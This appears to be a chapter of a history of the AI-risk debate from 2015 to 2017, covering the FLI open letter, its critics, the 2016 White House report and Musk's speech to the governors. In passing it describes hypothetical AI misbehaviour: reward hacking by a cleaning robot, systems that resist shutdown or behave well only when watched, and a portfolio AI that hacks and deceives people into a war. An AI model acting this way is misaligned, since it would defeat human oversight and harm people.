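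"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" distinguished verification from validity. Verification proves a statement of the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with a flawless proof, the system can be harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. In the paper's example, an engineer tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The engineer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof could catch this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of what people want that ψ could be checked against. The example of the machine that collects photographs of smiles raises the same worry, which the paper put in engineering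 terms.

The second half of the document applies the same four areas to AI that could learn as broadly as people and surpass them at most cognitive tasks. Verification becomes harder when a system rewrites itself many times. Validity becomes harder because nobody can write down human preferences in full, so a system might have to infer them from people's behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Control becomes harder because such a system has a reason to keep people from switching it off, and Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist. The last topic is the intelligence explosion, on which the document quotes at length from the report of the 2008–09 AAAI panel, including its "overall skepticism".

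"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", the paper that accompanied the letter, argued that a modest investment in safety research makes sense if the probability of superintelligent AI is more than negligible, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. It did not claim that such AI was likely soon. To show that confident denials can be unreliable, it cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. One famous mistake does not show that experts are usually wrong, but it counts against treating the probability as zero.

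Neither the letter nor the document contains a demand for regulation, though both recommend research that legislators could fund. Russell and colleagues treated policy as another subject for research. They listed qualities a good policy might have, such as rules that inspectors can verify and that do not stifle useful technology, and they mentioned the law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a US Federal Robotics Commission without endorsing it. Musk, who had leaned towards "regulatory oversight" in October, signed the letter, which left it out.

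Six months later, in July 2015, FLI did make a demand of governments, on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons. Its letter called for an international treaty to ban them, and more than 1,000 scientists and researchers signed it, according to WGBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015).

### Who signed

The letter had just over 70 signatories on the day of its release, all of them AI scientists or AI safety researchers, according to a notice from the Cambridge centre CSER, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number rose quickly because anyone could sign. The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) counted more than 150 the next day, and CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* later reported more than 1,000. When AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, reprinted the letter in its winter 2015 issue as *Research Priorities for Robust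 and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the editor put the figure at nearly 7,000. The counter on FLI's website has since reached 11,251.

The later totals are a poor measure of what AI researchers thought, since AI Magazine's editor listed artists, filmmakers and health-care professionals among the signatories. The early names are better evidence. Russell was first, followed by Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and by Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2008–09. Other early signatories included several former presidents of AAAI, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In the order AI Magazine printed, Musk was 37th and Hawking 46th.

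The signatures from AI researchers answer part of the complaint that the warnings came only from people outside the field, but it is hard to tell from a signature how worried the signatory was. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group devoted to the danger from superintelligence, signed the letter. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, and in 2016 he argued that the experts were not worried about that danger. The letter was mild enough for both men to sign, so the signatures show that many leading researchers thought the research it called for was worthwhile, but not that they expected a catastrophe.

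### From "potential pitfalls" to the end of humanity

In FLI's *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) listed coverage of the letter by the BBC, the Financial Times, Wired, CNBC, The Telegraph and others. Some reports were accurate. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) listed self-driving cars, weapons and the prospect of losing control of AI as subjects that the signatories wanted to study. Griffin's report for The Independent, *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (2015), also made clear that the letter called for research. But the newspaper put the two celebrities first, added the word "dangers" and illustrated the story with a picture of Hawking and the robots from *I, Robot*.

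Other outlets changed the letter's meaning. At CNET, Statt (2015) began *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer" able to enslave mankind was still decades away. He described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so that AI would not grow beyond human control, although the signatories had pledged nothing. On the Irish site Silicon Republic, Gorey's (2015) *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* described the letter as a "deal" to stop AI from ending humanity, under a picture of a Terminator. Gorey also wrongly told readers that FLI wanted more regulation, a serious error for anyone trying to work out what governments should do.

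Editors sometimes changed how the letter came across. The Malaysian newspaper The Star kept AFP's headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), but introduced the story with the words "Preventing a dystopian future" and described the signatories as afraid of "a real threat to humanity". Gizmodo's article was headlined *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks*, but its text stated clearly that the signatories did not want a ban. Its writer had also signed the letter. The Register joked about enslavement and asked whose side the actor Morgan Freeman was on, since he sat on FLI's advisory board but had not signed. It was also one of the few outlets to report that the letter was considerably more upbeat than Hawking and Musk had been.

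The letter itself contained little dramatic material, so The Register, The Independent and Silicon Republic repeated or summarised what Hawking and Musk had said the previous year about the end of humanity. Readers could easily conclude that the 70 original signatories shared those views.

Writing in Popular Science, a furious Erik Sofge accused journalists of presenting the letter as a call "to rein in AI R&D", and singled out the headlines of CNET and BBC News. He wrote that neither outlet had interviewed anyone who worked on the letter, and that quotations from Musk and Hawking had taken the place of reporting. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, told him she was alarmed that the press had fixed on superintelligence. She had hoped to show that AI researchers were responsible. Selman told him the letter was meant partly to calm the public. Superintelligence was "one angle that you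 could worry about", he said, "but it's not that big of a worry for us."

Sofge went too far when he wrote that journalists were lying. The research priorities do cover loss of control and the intelligence explosion, and FLI existed to reduce existential risks. He qualified his account almost immediately in an update to the article, reporting that Musk had just given FLI $10 million and admitting that he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. Musk's video announcement was much darker than the letter. He said that people might not be able to recover from some possible outcomes.

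### Musk's $10 million

Musk's gift was the most concrete result of the letter. FLI used it to set up a grant programme and opened applications on 22 January, less than two weeks after publishing the letter. According to Galef, the programme was open to AI researchers and to people working on related questions in economics, law, ethics and policy, roughly the same subjects that the research priorities covered.

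Russell received one of the grants. TimesLIVE's *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence* (2015), a New York Times story, described his work as a search for mathematical ways to keep "dumb programs" from conflicting with complex human values. It also disclosed that he sat on FLI's board. Pointing out the overlap was reasonable, though Russell was one of the few people in 2015 who had worked on the problem for long.

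The letter's request for research succeeded within days because one signatory was rich enough to fund the work himself. The research did not depend on government support, and no government had been persuaded to provide it. The White House did not publish its own report on AI until October 2016.

### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had led the Google Brain project and taken part in the AAAI panel of 2008–09. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared efforts to stop AI from turning evil with "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", and said he worked on neither. He said people might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and overpopulation might then become a terrible problem, but nobody could do anything useful about it now. He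 gave a shorter version of the comparison at a conference in San Francisco a year later and, according to Fortune (2016), added that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

One of Ng's reasons was that he saw no realistic path from current software to software that would "turn evil". He told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that programs were becoming more intelligent but that this did not mean they were about to become sentient. This is a good answer to the films, but it doesn't work well against Russell, who did not think sentience mattered. "The misunderstanding is thinking that there is only a threat if there is consciousness," Russell said in the TimesLIVE story.

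Ng also thought that human-level AI was very far off, and he cited machine translation as evidence. Programs had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He suggested that AI that might turn evil was hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, but admitted that he did not know. Other sceptics gave much shorter estimates. In The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, an AI researcher wrote that researchers in his field had been predicting success in 30 or 40 years for the last 30 or 40 years, and that he would still say the same. He considered climate change more urgent. But Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars depends on his longer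 estimate, and does not suit a problem that may arrive in 40 years.

The third reason was that nobody could work on the problem productively yet. Russell and colleagues had a direct reply, since their document was a list of things to work on. One method they recommended, inverse reinforcement learning, came partly from a paper that Ng had written with Russell in 2000. Ng's point still had some merit, because much of the long-term research was abstract mathematics about idealised agents, and nobody in 2015 could be sure that the results would apply to the systems engineers eventually built. Russell and colleagues also acknowledged that little work existed on how machines' concepts would hold up in unfamiliar situations.

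Finally, Ng believed that talk of killer robots distracted people from unemployment. He told Garling that self-driving vehicles might affect 3.5 million American truck drivers and that business and government leaders needed to discuss it seriously. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also covered jobs and put them first. Ng's claim about distraction holds only if leaders would have spent more time on truck drivers had Hawking and Musk kept quiet, and he offered no evidence of that.

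### Researchers against celebrities

By early 2015 some journalists were presenting the subject as a dispute between famous outsiders and people who knew the technology. Dina Bass and Jack Clark reported for Bloomberg in February that AI researchers disagreed with Musk. In March, Fortune's *Forget the naysayers* contrasted experts who saw no threat with Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates. Gates had said he did not understand why some people were not concerned. Sofge returned to the subject in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, where he acknowledged that he might be wrong and printed researchers' answers to his questions almost unedited.

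Selman had given Sofge the most technical argument against an intelligence explosion. For many computing problems, the work required grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a much more powerful machine can handle only slightly larger ones. A program that improved itself would therefore face increasing difficulties that more computers alone could not overcome. Selman said that people who had worked in AI for 20 or 30 years understood this better than newcomers. He also said that computers might reach human level at particular skills, such as vision and speech, within 10 or 20 years, but might face fundamental barriers in programming and mathematics.

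The argument is a reason to doubt that capabilities would rise suddenly, but exponential difficulty does not imply that they would stop at the human level. The argument also does not address the problem of badly chosen goals. Selman did not rule out superintelligence. He thought that "a few people" should work on defining the problem, much as theoretical physicists might calculate the effects of a cosmic catastrophe. He and Russell disagreed largely about how many people should do the work and how soon.

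The headlines also overstated the division between researchers and celebrities. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied with a list of AI researchers who took the danger seriously. One was David McAllester, the member of the 2008–09 panel who had expected computers to outthink people. He thought intelligent machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves. The list shows that some researchers were worried, but neither it nor a handful of interviews can establish what most of the field believed.

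The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, mocked AI "alarmists" by giving them its "Luddite Award". The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, so the award amounted to a charge of hostility to technology. That charge would have fit Joy, who wanted to stop some kinds of research altogether, but it does not fit the founders of DeepMind, who signed the letter while trying to build general AI. Russell and colleagues knew that people had called their agenda "anti-AI" and wrote that they "vigorously contest this characterization".

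### The dispute over Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and argued in MIT Technology Review that they did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that many prominent AI experts had acknowledged the possibility of an existential risk.

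They also restated the worry about badly chosen goals and warned that people might be unable to undo what such a system did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the problem in 1960, and nobody had solved it since.

According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe and Russell objected to the survey's design and thought Etzioni had interpreted the answers misleadingly. They compared his results with those of a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom and found the two similar. Etzioni's response, published on 2 November 2016, included an apology. The institute was not neutral, since Bostrom directed it and Dafoe was one of its research associates, but the apology suggests that at least some of the criticism was fair.

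If the results were similar, the two sides disagreed little about the data. Surveys like these ask researchers when they expect machines to match or surpass people. Someone who answers "in 50 years" may be relaxed or worried, depending on how long they expect the safety research to take, so neither Etzioni nor his critics could infer a researcher's level of concern from the date alone.

### Dylan Matthews changes his mind

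Journalists also had doubts. In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a writer at Vox, attended a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He knew them mainly for charity work on malaria nets and campaigns against hen cages, but found them talking mostly about AI. The main panel consisted of Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

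Matthews wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could help the world's poorest people. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad, and because of it the organisers restricted journalists' reporting from later conferences. His objection, unlike Ng's, was about whether the danger deserved priority over malaria, which someone could doubt while accepting that the danger was possible.

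Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, withdrew the criticism. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong, because he had not taken the technology remotely seriously enough. Several people he had met at the conference went on to do influential work, among them Chris Olah, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic and helped create the study of what happens inside neural networks. The people he met had disagreed among themselves about the dangers, and Matthews did not say that he should have adopted any one of their views. His mistake had been to dismiss the possibility that AI would soon become hugely important.

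He is not impartial, since he now works for the grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. The successes he lists are also better evidence that AI became important than that it will escape human control. His explanation of his mistake is more useful, because it does not depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. He distrusted anything that resembled futurism, and he thought an argument about machines that did not exist required too many leaps of imagination. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them.

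He also reasoned in 2015 that if the danger were real, banks and insurers would be preparing for it and mainstream computer scientists would be issuing big joint statements, as climate scientists did. Mainstream computer scientists had in fact issued a joint statement that January, and thousands of people had signed it by the end of the year. But the statement was about benefits, research and "potential pitfalls", so a reader looking for an alarm from the experts would not have found one there.

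## The first government assessments, 2015 and 2016

In October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which directly addressed the warnings about superintelligence. The council thought the danger should have "little impact on current policy", but it favoured research on long-term risks and discussed how to tell whether general AI was getting closer. Officials had asked the public for advice before writing the report. Several of the people and organisations that had issued warnings replied, mostly to ask for research. One of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advised against broad regulation.

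### How the White House gathered opinions

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US President, announced its work on AI on 3 May 2016. The same month, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, gained a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Security Agency. One of their tasks was to watch for milestones in AI development.

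OSTP and its partners held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July. The Pittsburgh workshop on 28 June, organised with Carnegie Mellon University, was about safety and control. The others dealt with law, the public good, emerging uses of AI and the economy. More than 2,000 people attended in person, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

OSTP also invited anyone to submit written comments of up to 2,000 words on any of eleven topics, including safety and control. The deadline was 22 July, less than four weeks after the request appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. On 6 September, Felten and Lyons (2016), two of the officials in charge, announced the publication of all 161 responses.

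The responses that OSTP (2016) released show what people on both sides of the dispute about superintelligence wanted officials to hear. They are not a survey of opinion, because the respondents volunteered and many had other concerns. For example, the American College of Radiology discussed medical images, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights discussed biased data in hiring and policing.

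### What the people who were worried asked for

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute proposed four "shovel ready" research topics that scientists could start on immediately. The first was scalable oversight, which meant finding methods to keep a system that learns from people's feedback behaving as intended when that feedback becomes rare or stops. Such a system may behave well while people are checking it, but they can't check everything it does when it acts independently.

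Interruptibility meant ensuring that a system would not resist being switched off, which was also the aim of the research on "corrigible" systems in the 2015 priorities. The institute had already studied this problem with researchers at DeepMind. The third topic was reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to its objective, as the robot vacuum cleaner does when it dumps its dirt. The last was value learning, which meant working out what people want without direct feedback. This is difficult because people do not always act rationally.

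The institute's proposals appear among the extracts in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a post that collected responses about safety and the long-term future. MIRI also submitted responses. Nate Soares, who had been on the conference panel that troubled Dylan Matthews in 2015, rejected the film version of the danger, in which machines become conscious and rebel. He repeated the worry that machines might pursue badly chosen goals "all too well".

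Soares wanted specialists in machine learning, program verification and the mathematics of decision-making to work together on the problem. In the long term, he wanted policymakers to give developers reasons to cooperate across companies and countries instead of racing one another. But he recommended "against broad regulatory interventions". He wrote that experts were very uncertain about the future of AI and that AI research could save lives in the near term.

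His colleague Andrew Critch criticised the habits of machine learning researchers, who often found it faster to build something and see what happened than to work out beforehand what it would do. Critch thought this was useful for the systems of 2016 but the wrong way to build a superintelligent machine. He wanted the field to learn from computer security, where engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

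Two other respondents argued for public funding. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote that companies invest in AI research because it leads to valuable products, which can leave safety and ethics research underfunded. He asked for more funding for the topics in the research priorities that had accompanied the 2015 open letter. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a non-profit research company, wrote that public funding could help researchers start work early on systems that learn what their users want, rather than react after serious problems had occurred.

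One of the gloomiest responses came from Manuel Beltran, who worked for the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. He considered the benefits of narrow AI self-evident, but thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He also feared that the richest and most powerful people would one day copy their brains into software and multiply their influence. Beltran was not one of the celebrities or members of existential-risk institutes usually associated with the dispute.

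Huw Price of the Cambridge centre answered the charge of science fiction by quoting I. J. Good. Good had tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultraintelligent" machine by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes. Someone had put Keynes's value to the economy at £100 billion, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be a loss instead of a gain. Good knew his remarks might seem fanciful but considered them "worthy of emphasis outside science fiction".

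### What the sceptics told officials

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote the most dismissive of the longer replies that OSTP published. He wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and "high-school debate clubs". He argued that officials should avoid talking about hypothetical catastrophes, because such talk invites reckless regulation, and should intervene only once the prospect of harm became realistic enough to justify it.

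Hagemann nevertheless quoted the Future of Life Institute approvingly on supporting safety research, and cited OpenAI as evidence that private organisations were already thinking about the more speculative dangers. His case for leaving those dangers to private organisations therefore rested partly on the work of people who took the warnings seriously. He also wanted regulators to wait for a cost-benefit analysis that weighed real harms against real benefits. That test is sensible for drones or cars, which cause accidents that people can count, but it is hard to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened, because the evidence might come too late to be useful.

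The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents American businesses, misunderstood the argument. Tim Day wrote on its behalf that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, which he considered a misunderstanding of AI. Soares had rejected that idea in his own response, and Russell had rejected it publicly the year before. Day wanted the government to support basic research into safety and bias, but he thought existing laws and regulators covered AI well and that broad new rules would be a mistake.

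The government relations committee of AAAI, the scientific society whose panel had discussed these questions in 2008–09, replied to OSTP that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI", though it gave no figures. It blamed public fears on Bostrom's book and prominent people from other fields. But the committee also wrote that AI research had not always attended to the risks of serious errors. It called for a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" and said research to make AI safer was urgently needed.

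AAAI's committee went further than anything in MIRI's extracts by suggesting that the government consider whether some uses of AI required limits on speed and scale so that people could stay in control. AI systems can make decisions faster, and on a larger scale, than people can follow, as had already happened in high-speed financial trading. The committee regarded losing control of an AI system as no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. Bostrom and Soares saw a difference, because a sufficiently capable system might work against the people trying to regain control.

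The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". It wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. The group thought exaggerated optimism was harmful too, because people might trust AI systems in situations the systems could not handle, and disappointment might then cause a backlash against research. It called for more research on making AI reliable and asked officials to consult AI researchers and their professional societies before making decisions.

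Some respondents wanted officials to publicly dispute the warnings. The Center for Data Innovation asked OSTP to help dispel "alarmist myths", including the belief that AI would wipe out humanity. The center was affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which had given AI "alarmists" its Luddite Award. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that used AI in its work for the government, accused "tech billionaires", the media and entertainment companies of creating hysteria. It feared that talk of killer robots would hold back useful research and distract from better-founded worries, such as errors by software that helps decide prison sentences. Both organizations had an interest in the technology's success, though Andrew Ng shared their concern about distraction.

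DeepMind's three founders had signed the open letter, but the company's response did not discuss superintelligence or the possibility that people might lose control of the general AI it hoped to build. The response described AI as a tool that humans would "design, control and direct". The most specific restriction DeepMind requested was an international treaty to ban autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without meaningful human control.

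### Where the two sides agreed

The National Science and Technology Council reported a general consensus among respondents that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. They preferred to adapt existing rules, such as by updating vehicle safety law to cover self-driving cars. Many still wanted rules or standards for particular uses. AAAI called for model laws on who is responsible for an AI system's decisions, and the radiologists wanted safety standards for medical imaging.

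William Rinehart of the American Action Forum, another think tank, told OSTP that broad regulation could not work because AI had too many different uses. He warned against following the European Union, which he said was considering a broad effort to limit the use of AI.

In 2014 Musk had leaned towards national or international oversight. Two years later MIRI, one of the organisations most concerned about superintelligence, told the White House not to regulate broadly. Respondents who took the danger seriously and those who ridiculed it gave officials much the same advice, so officials who followed it were not overruling MIRI in favour of industry.

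The two sides also overlapped on research. Google and its sister company X both recommended the agenda in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Google researchers and others. The paper covers practical faults, such as a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it. Two of its topics, reward hacking and scalable oversight, were also on Bostrom's list, and an engineer could work on them without believing in superintelligence. The remaining dispute was over how much of this research to fund and whether to include problems that would arise only with much more capable machines.

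### The White House's argument

In its October 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. It noted that many decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little headway, and each narrow application seemed to need its own methods. The Council therefore agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In a letter at the front of the report, President Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, and his chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called human-level general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

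Some of the Council's own evidence was less reassuring. The Council acknowledged in a footnote that expert estimates for general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who answered thought general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. For someone with that view to think it "very unlikely" by 2036, they would have to place nearly all of that probability between 2036 and 2040. The Council considered the survey's predictions highly uncertain.

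The Council cited Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, as an example of how experts tend to be too optimistic. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The Council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. That is a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including the forecast that general AI was decades away. In image recognition, by contrast with chess, the Council wrote that the pace of improvement had surprised experts. The best system's error rate on a well-known test had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent.

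The Council then described the intelligence explosion and the fear that humans might end up "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It considered the explosion possible but doubted it was likely, and suggested that machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually after passing the human level. It attributed the fear to science fiction and to "some influential industry leaders", and the more hopeful view to "many researchers". The Council did not mention here that Stuart Russell, whose textbook it had cited a page or two earlier, shared the fear.

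The Council argued that in the near and medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for the speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". It concluded that the long-term fears "should not be the main driver" of policy, although prudence required some attention to them.

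The Council accepted that harmful superintelligence might someday be possible, but gave it a low priority and explained why.

### Policies on which the two cases differ

The argument works well for some policies. Research on reward hacking helps the makers of cleaning robots and might also help the makers of a superintelligence. A government that hires more people who understand AI will be better prepared in either case. But the merits of at least four other policies depend on whether the fears are justified.

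One question is how quickly to develop AI. The National Science and Technology Council wanted the government to encourage the technology by publishing data for training AI systems, offering prizes and becoming an early customer. Faster progress brings the benefits sooner, but if general AI might escape human control, it also leaves less time to learn how to prevent that. The Future of Life Institute wanted to speed up safety research rather than slow AI down, but even on that view the government should care whether AI advances faster than safety research.

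Which harms a government worries about also affects the research it funds. A government concerned only with existing harms would fund research on biased data, privacy and car crashes. It would have little reason to fund mathematical research on systems that resist being switched off, since no product in 2016 was capable enough for that to be a serious danger. If the fears about advanced AI are justified, that research might need to start decades before anyone uses the results.

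A third difference is what companies must disclose. The Council noted that commercial laboratories regularly published their findings, but that progress would become harder to follow if competition made them more secretive. A government that believed the warnings would want a legal right to know what the most advanced laboratories were building, while one that did not would see mandatory disclosure mostly as a burden on business.

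In most industries, competition leads to better and cheaper products. Soares wanted to discourage a race between developers towards general AI, and a government that agreed with him might give up some of the benefits of competition so that developers had time to make their systems safe.

The second step of the Council's argument depends on the first, even though the Council wrote "almost exactly" and limited its claim to the near and medium term. The policies are nearly the same only if there is plenty of time. A law on disclosure could wait if general AI was fifty years away, but the Council's range of estimates began at 2030, fourteen years away.

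Another weakness is that the Council compared the two sets of policies in this passage but not the possible losses from choosing the wrong one. Where the policies coincide, it does not matter whether the fears are justified. Where they differ, the government has to weigh the loss from an unnecessary precaution against the loss from omitting a necessary one, which could include human extinction. Someone who thought the danger very unlikely could still reach the Council's conclusion, but would have to make that comparison first.

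### Research and milestones

The National Science and Technology Council's first nine numbered recommendations covered public data, technical expertise in government, self-driving vehicles, drones and air traffic control, and none concerned general AI. The warnings had more influence on the discussion of research and on a section about monitoring progress.

The Council thought society would benefit from timely forecasts of AI and suggested three ways to produce them. Researchers could survey experts repeatedly and watch how their judgments changed. They could run forecasting tournaments, such as prediction markets, in which people earn money for being right. Or they could analyse trends in scientific publications and patents. The Council also wanted the government to follow developments in other countries, to get early warning of any that required a change in US policy.

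Officials had asked researchers at the workshops how the government could recognise that general AI might be approaching. Some said they would look for a single system that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that did all the routine cleaning of a house as well as a person. Others would look for one method that replaced several separate ones. A third group named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned from one task to new ones. Large language models have since come close to the second milestone, because one method is now used to translate, answer questions and write software.

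These milestones were useful indicators, but they could protect people only if someone acted when they were reached. The Council presented them as a valuable line of research and did not, in this discussion, connect them to any decision, such as spending more on safety or requiring companies to report on their work.

The Council drew on earlier efforts to forecast AI's future, including the AAAI panel of 2008–09, the Puerto Rico conference and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The Stanford study had published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. Its panel included Oren Etzioni, who argued that year that experts did not fear superintelligence, and Ryan Calo, who had proposed a federal robotics commission. The panel looked only as far as 2030, and the White House did not expect general AI to exist by then.

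### MIRI's verdict and Obama's remarks

MIRI called the result "very promising" and described the recommendations on general AI as reasonable, although the report gave MIRI's main concern little weight in current policy. The White House had discussed general AI seriously, recommended investment in long-term research, and covered the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It had also cited a paper on the history of AI predictions that MIRI regarded as its own. The report did not recommend broad regulation, which MIRI had opposed. MIRI hoped the report would lead to a deeper and more sustained discussion among researchers.

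MIRI's approval is good evidence that the report was not hostile to people who worried about superintelligence. It is weaker evidence that the government had done enough, because MIRI had asked for little that would have been politically difficult, and the recommendation to invest that it welcomed did not itself provide any money.

Obama answered questions about the danger, and about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in an interview with Wired that MIRI quoted alongside the report. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away", and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he said he had spoken to people "like Elon Musk" about the danger, and he saw "some prudence" in thinking about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon".

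Obama said that general AI might be three or five decades away, if it came at all. If people could see it coming over that period, he expected "our kids, or our grandkids" to "figure it out". This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the benchmarks are reliable. The researchers who wanted to start safety research in 2016 were worried about two cases in which it would fail. An intelligence explosion might leave little time between the first clear sign and the arrival of an uncontrollable machine, or the necessary safety research might take longer than the warning allowed.

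## Musk's 2017 call for regulation before the US governors

On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk told a meeting of US state governors in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI was "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and that government had to regulate it before it did serious harm. When two governors asked what he had in mind, he said government should first find out what AI developers were doing and then write rules. Several AI researchers and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, criticised the speech, and some people suspected Musk of promoting himself. That December, members of Congress introduced a bill to study AI, and in 2018 California's legislature endorsed a list of AI principles that Musk had signed. None of the sponsors mentioned the speech when they publicly explained why they wanted these measures.

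### An hour with the governors

Musk was the guest of Nevada governor Brian Sandoval, the incoming chair of the National Governors Association. According to the association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear*, they would discuss new technologies in energy and transport. Sandoval had helped bring Tesla's battery factory to Nevada in 2014, as the Pahrump Valley Times reported. Musk told the audience that the state's tax relief was worth $50 million to $60 million a year to the company.

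According to the Singju Post's transcript of the session, Musk began by warning the governors about regulation in general. He said rules were "immortal" and stayed in force long after they stopped making sense. His example was the early laws that required someone to walk ahead of a motor car with a lantern.

Sandoval then asked whether robots would take everyone's jobs. He was grinning, according to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, but Musk answered seriously. He said he had seen the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it, but that they would not know how to react "until people see robots going down the street killing people".

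Musk said that governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and that the process takes years. He thought this had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because their failures hurt some people without endangering society as a whole. For AI, he said, regulation that came this way would come too late. He also said that companies were in a race and any that held back would be crushed by its competitors, so only a regulator could make them all pause until it was convinced that they could safely continue. Nate Soares of MIRI had raised the same worry about a race in his response to the White House the year before, but had advised against broad regulation.

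Sandoval next asked about Tesla's new car, the Model 3. Seven other governors then asked questions, five of them about batteries, the hacking of cars, petrol prices, Tesla's share price or NASA.

John Hickenlooper of Colorado, a Democrat, returned to AI and asked what a group of leaders should do about it. Musk said they should start by learning as much as possible. He pointed to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion Go player, and to robots that learned to walk within hours. He then explained, as he had not in his 2014 tweets, how software could do great harm without a robot's body.

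Musk described an AI whose only goal is to raise the value of a share portfolio. It could buy shares in arms manufacturers, bet against consumer goods companies, and start a war. To start the war, it might hack an airline's computers, route a passenger jet over a war zone, and send an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft was overhead. Musk was alluding to the downing of a Malaysia Airlines jet over Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he did not believe an AI had caused it.

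The AI in this story hates nobody and pursues exactly the goal its owners gave it, like the machine that collects photographs of smiles. The story explained the danger much better than Musk's 2014 talk of a demon. But such an AI would have to plan, hack and deceive people. AlphaGo and the walking robots were narrow systems that could do none of this, and Musk did not explain how engineers would get from them to an AI that could.

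### Ducey's objection and Musk's request

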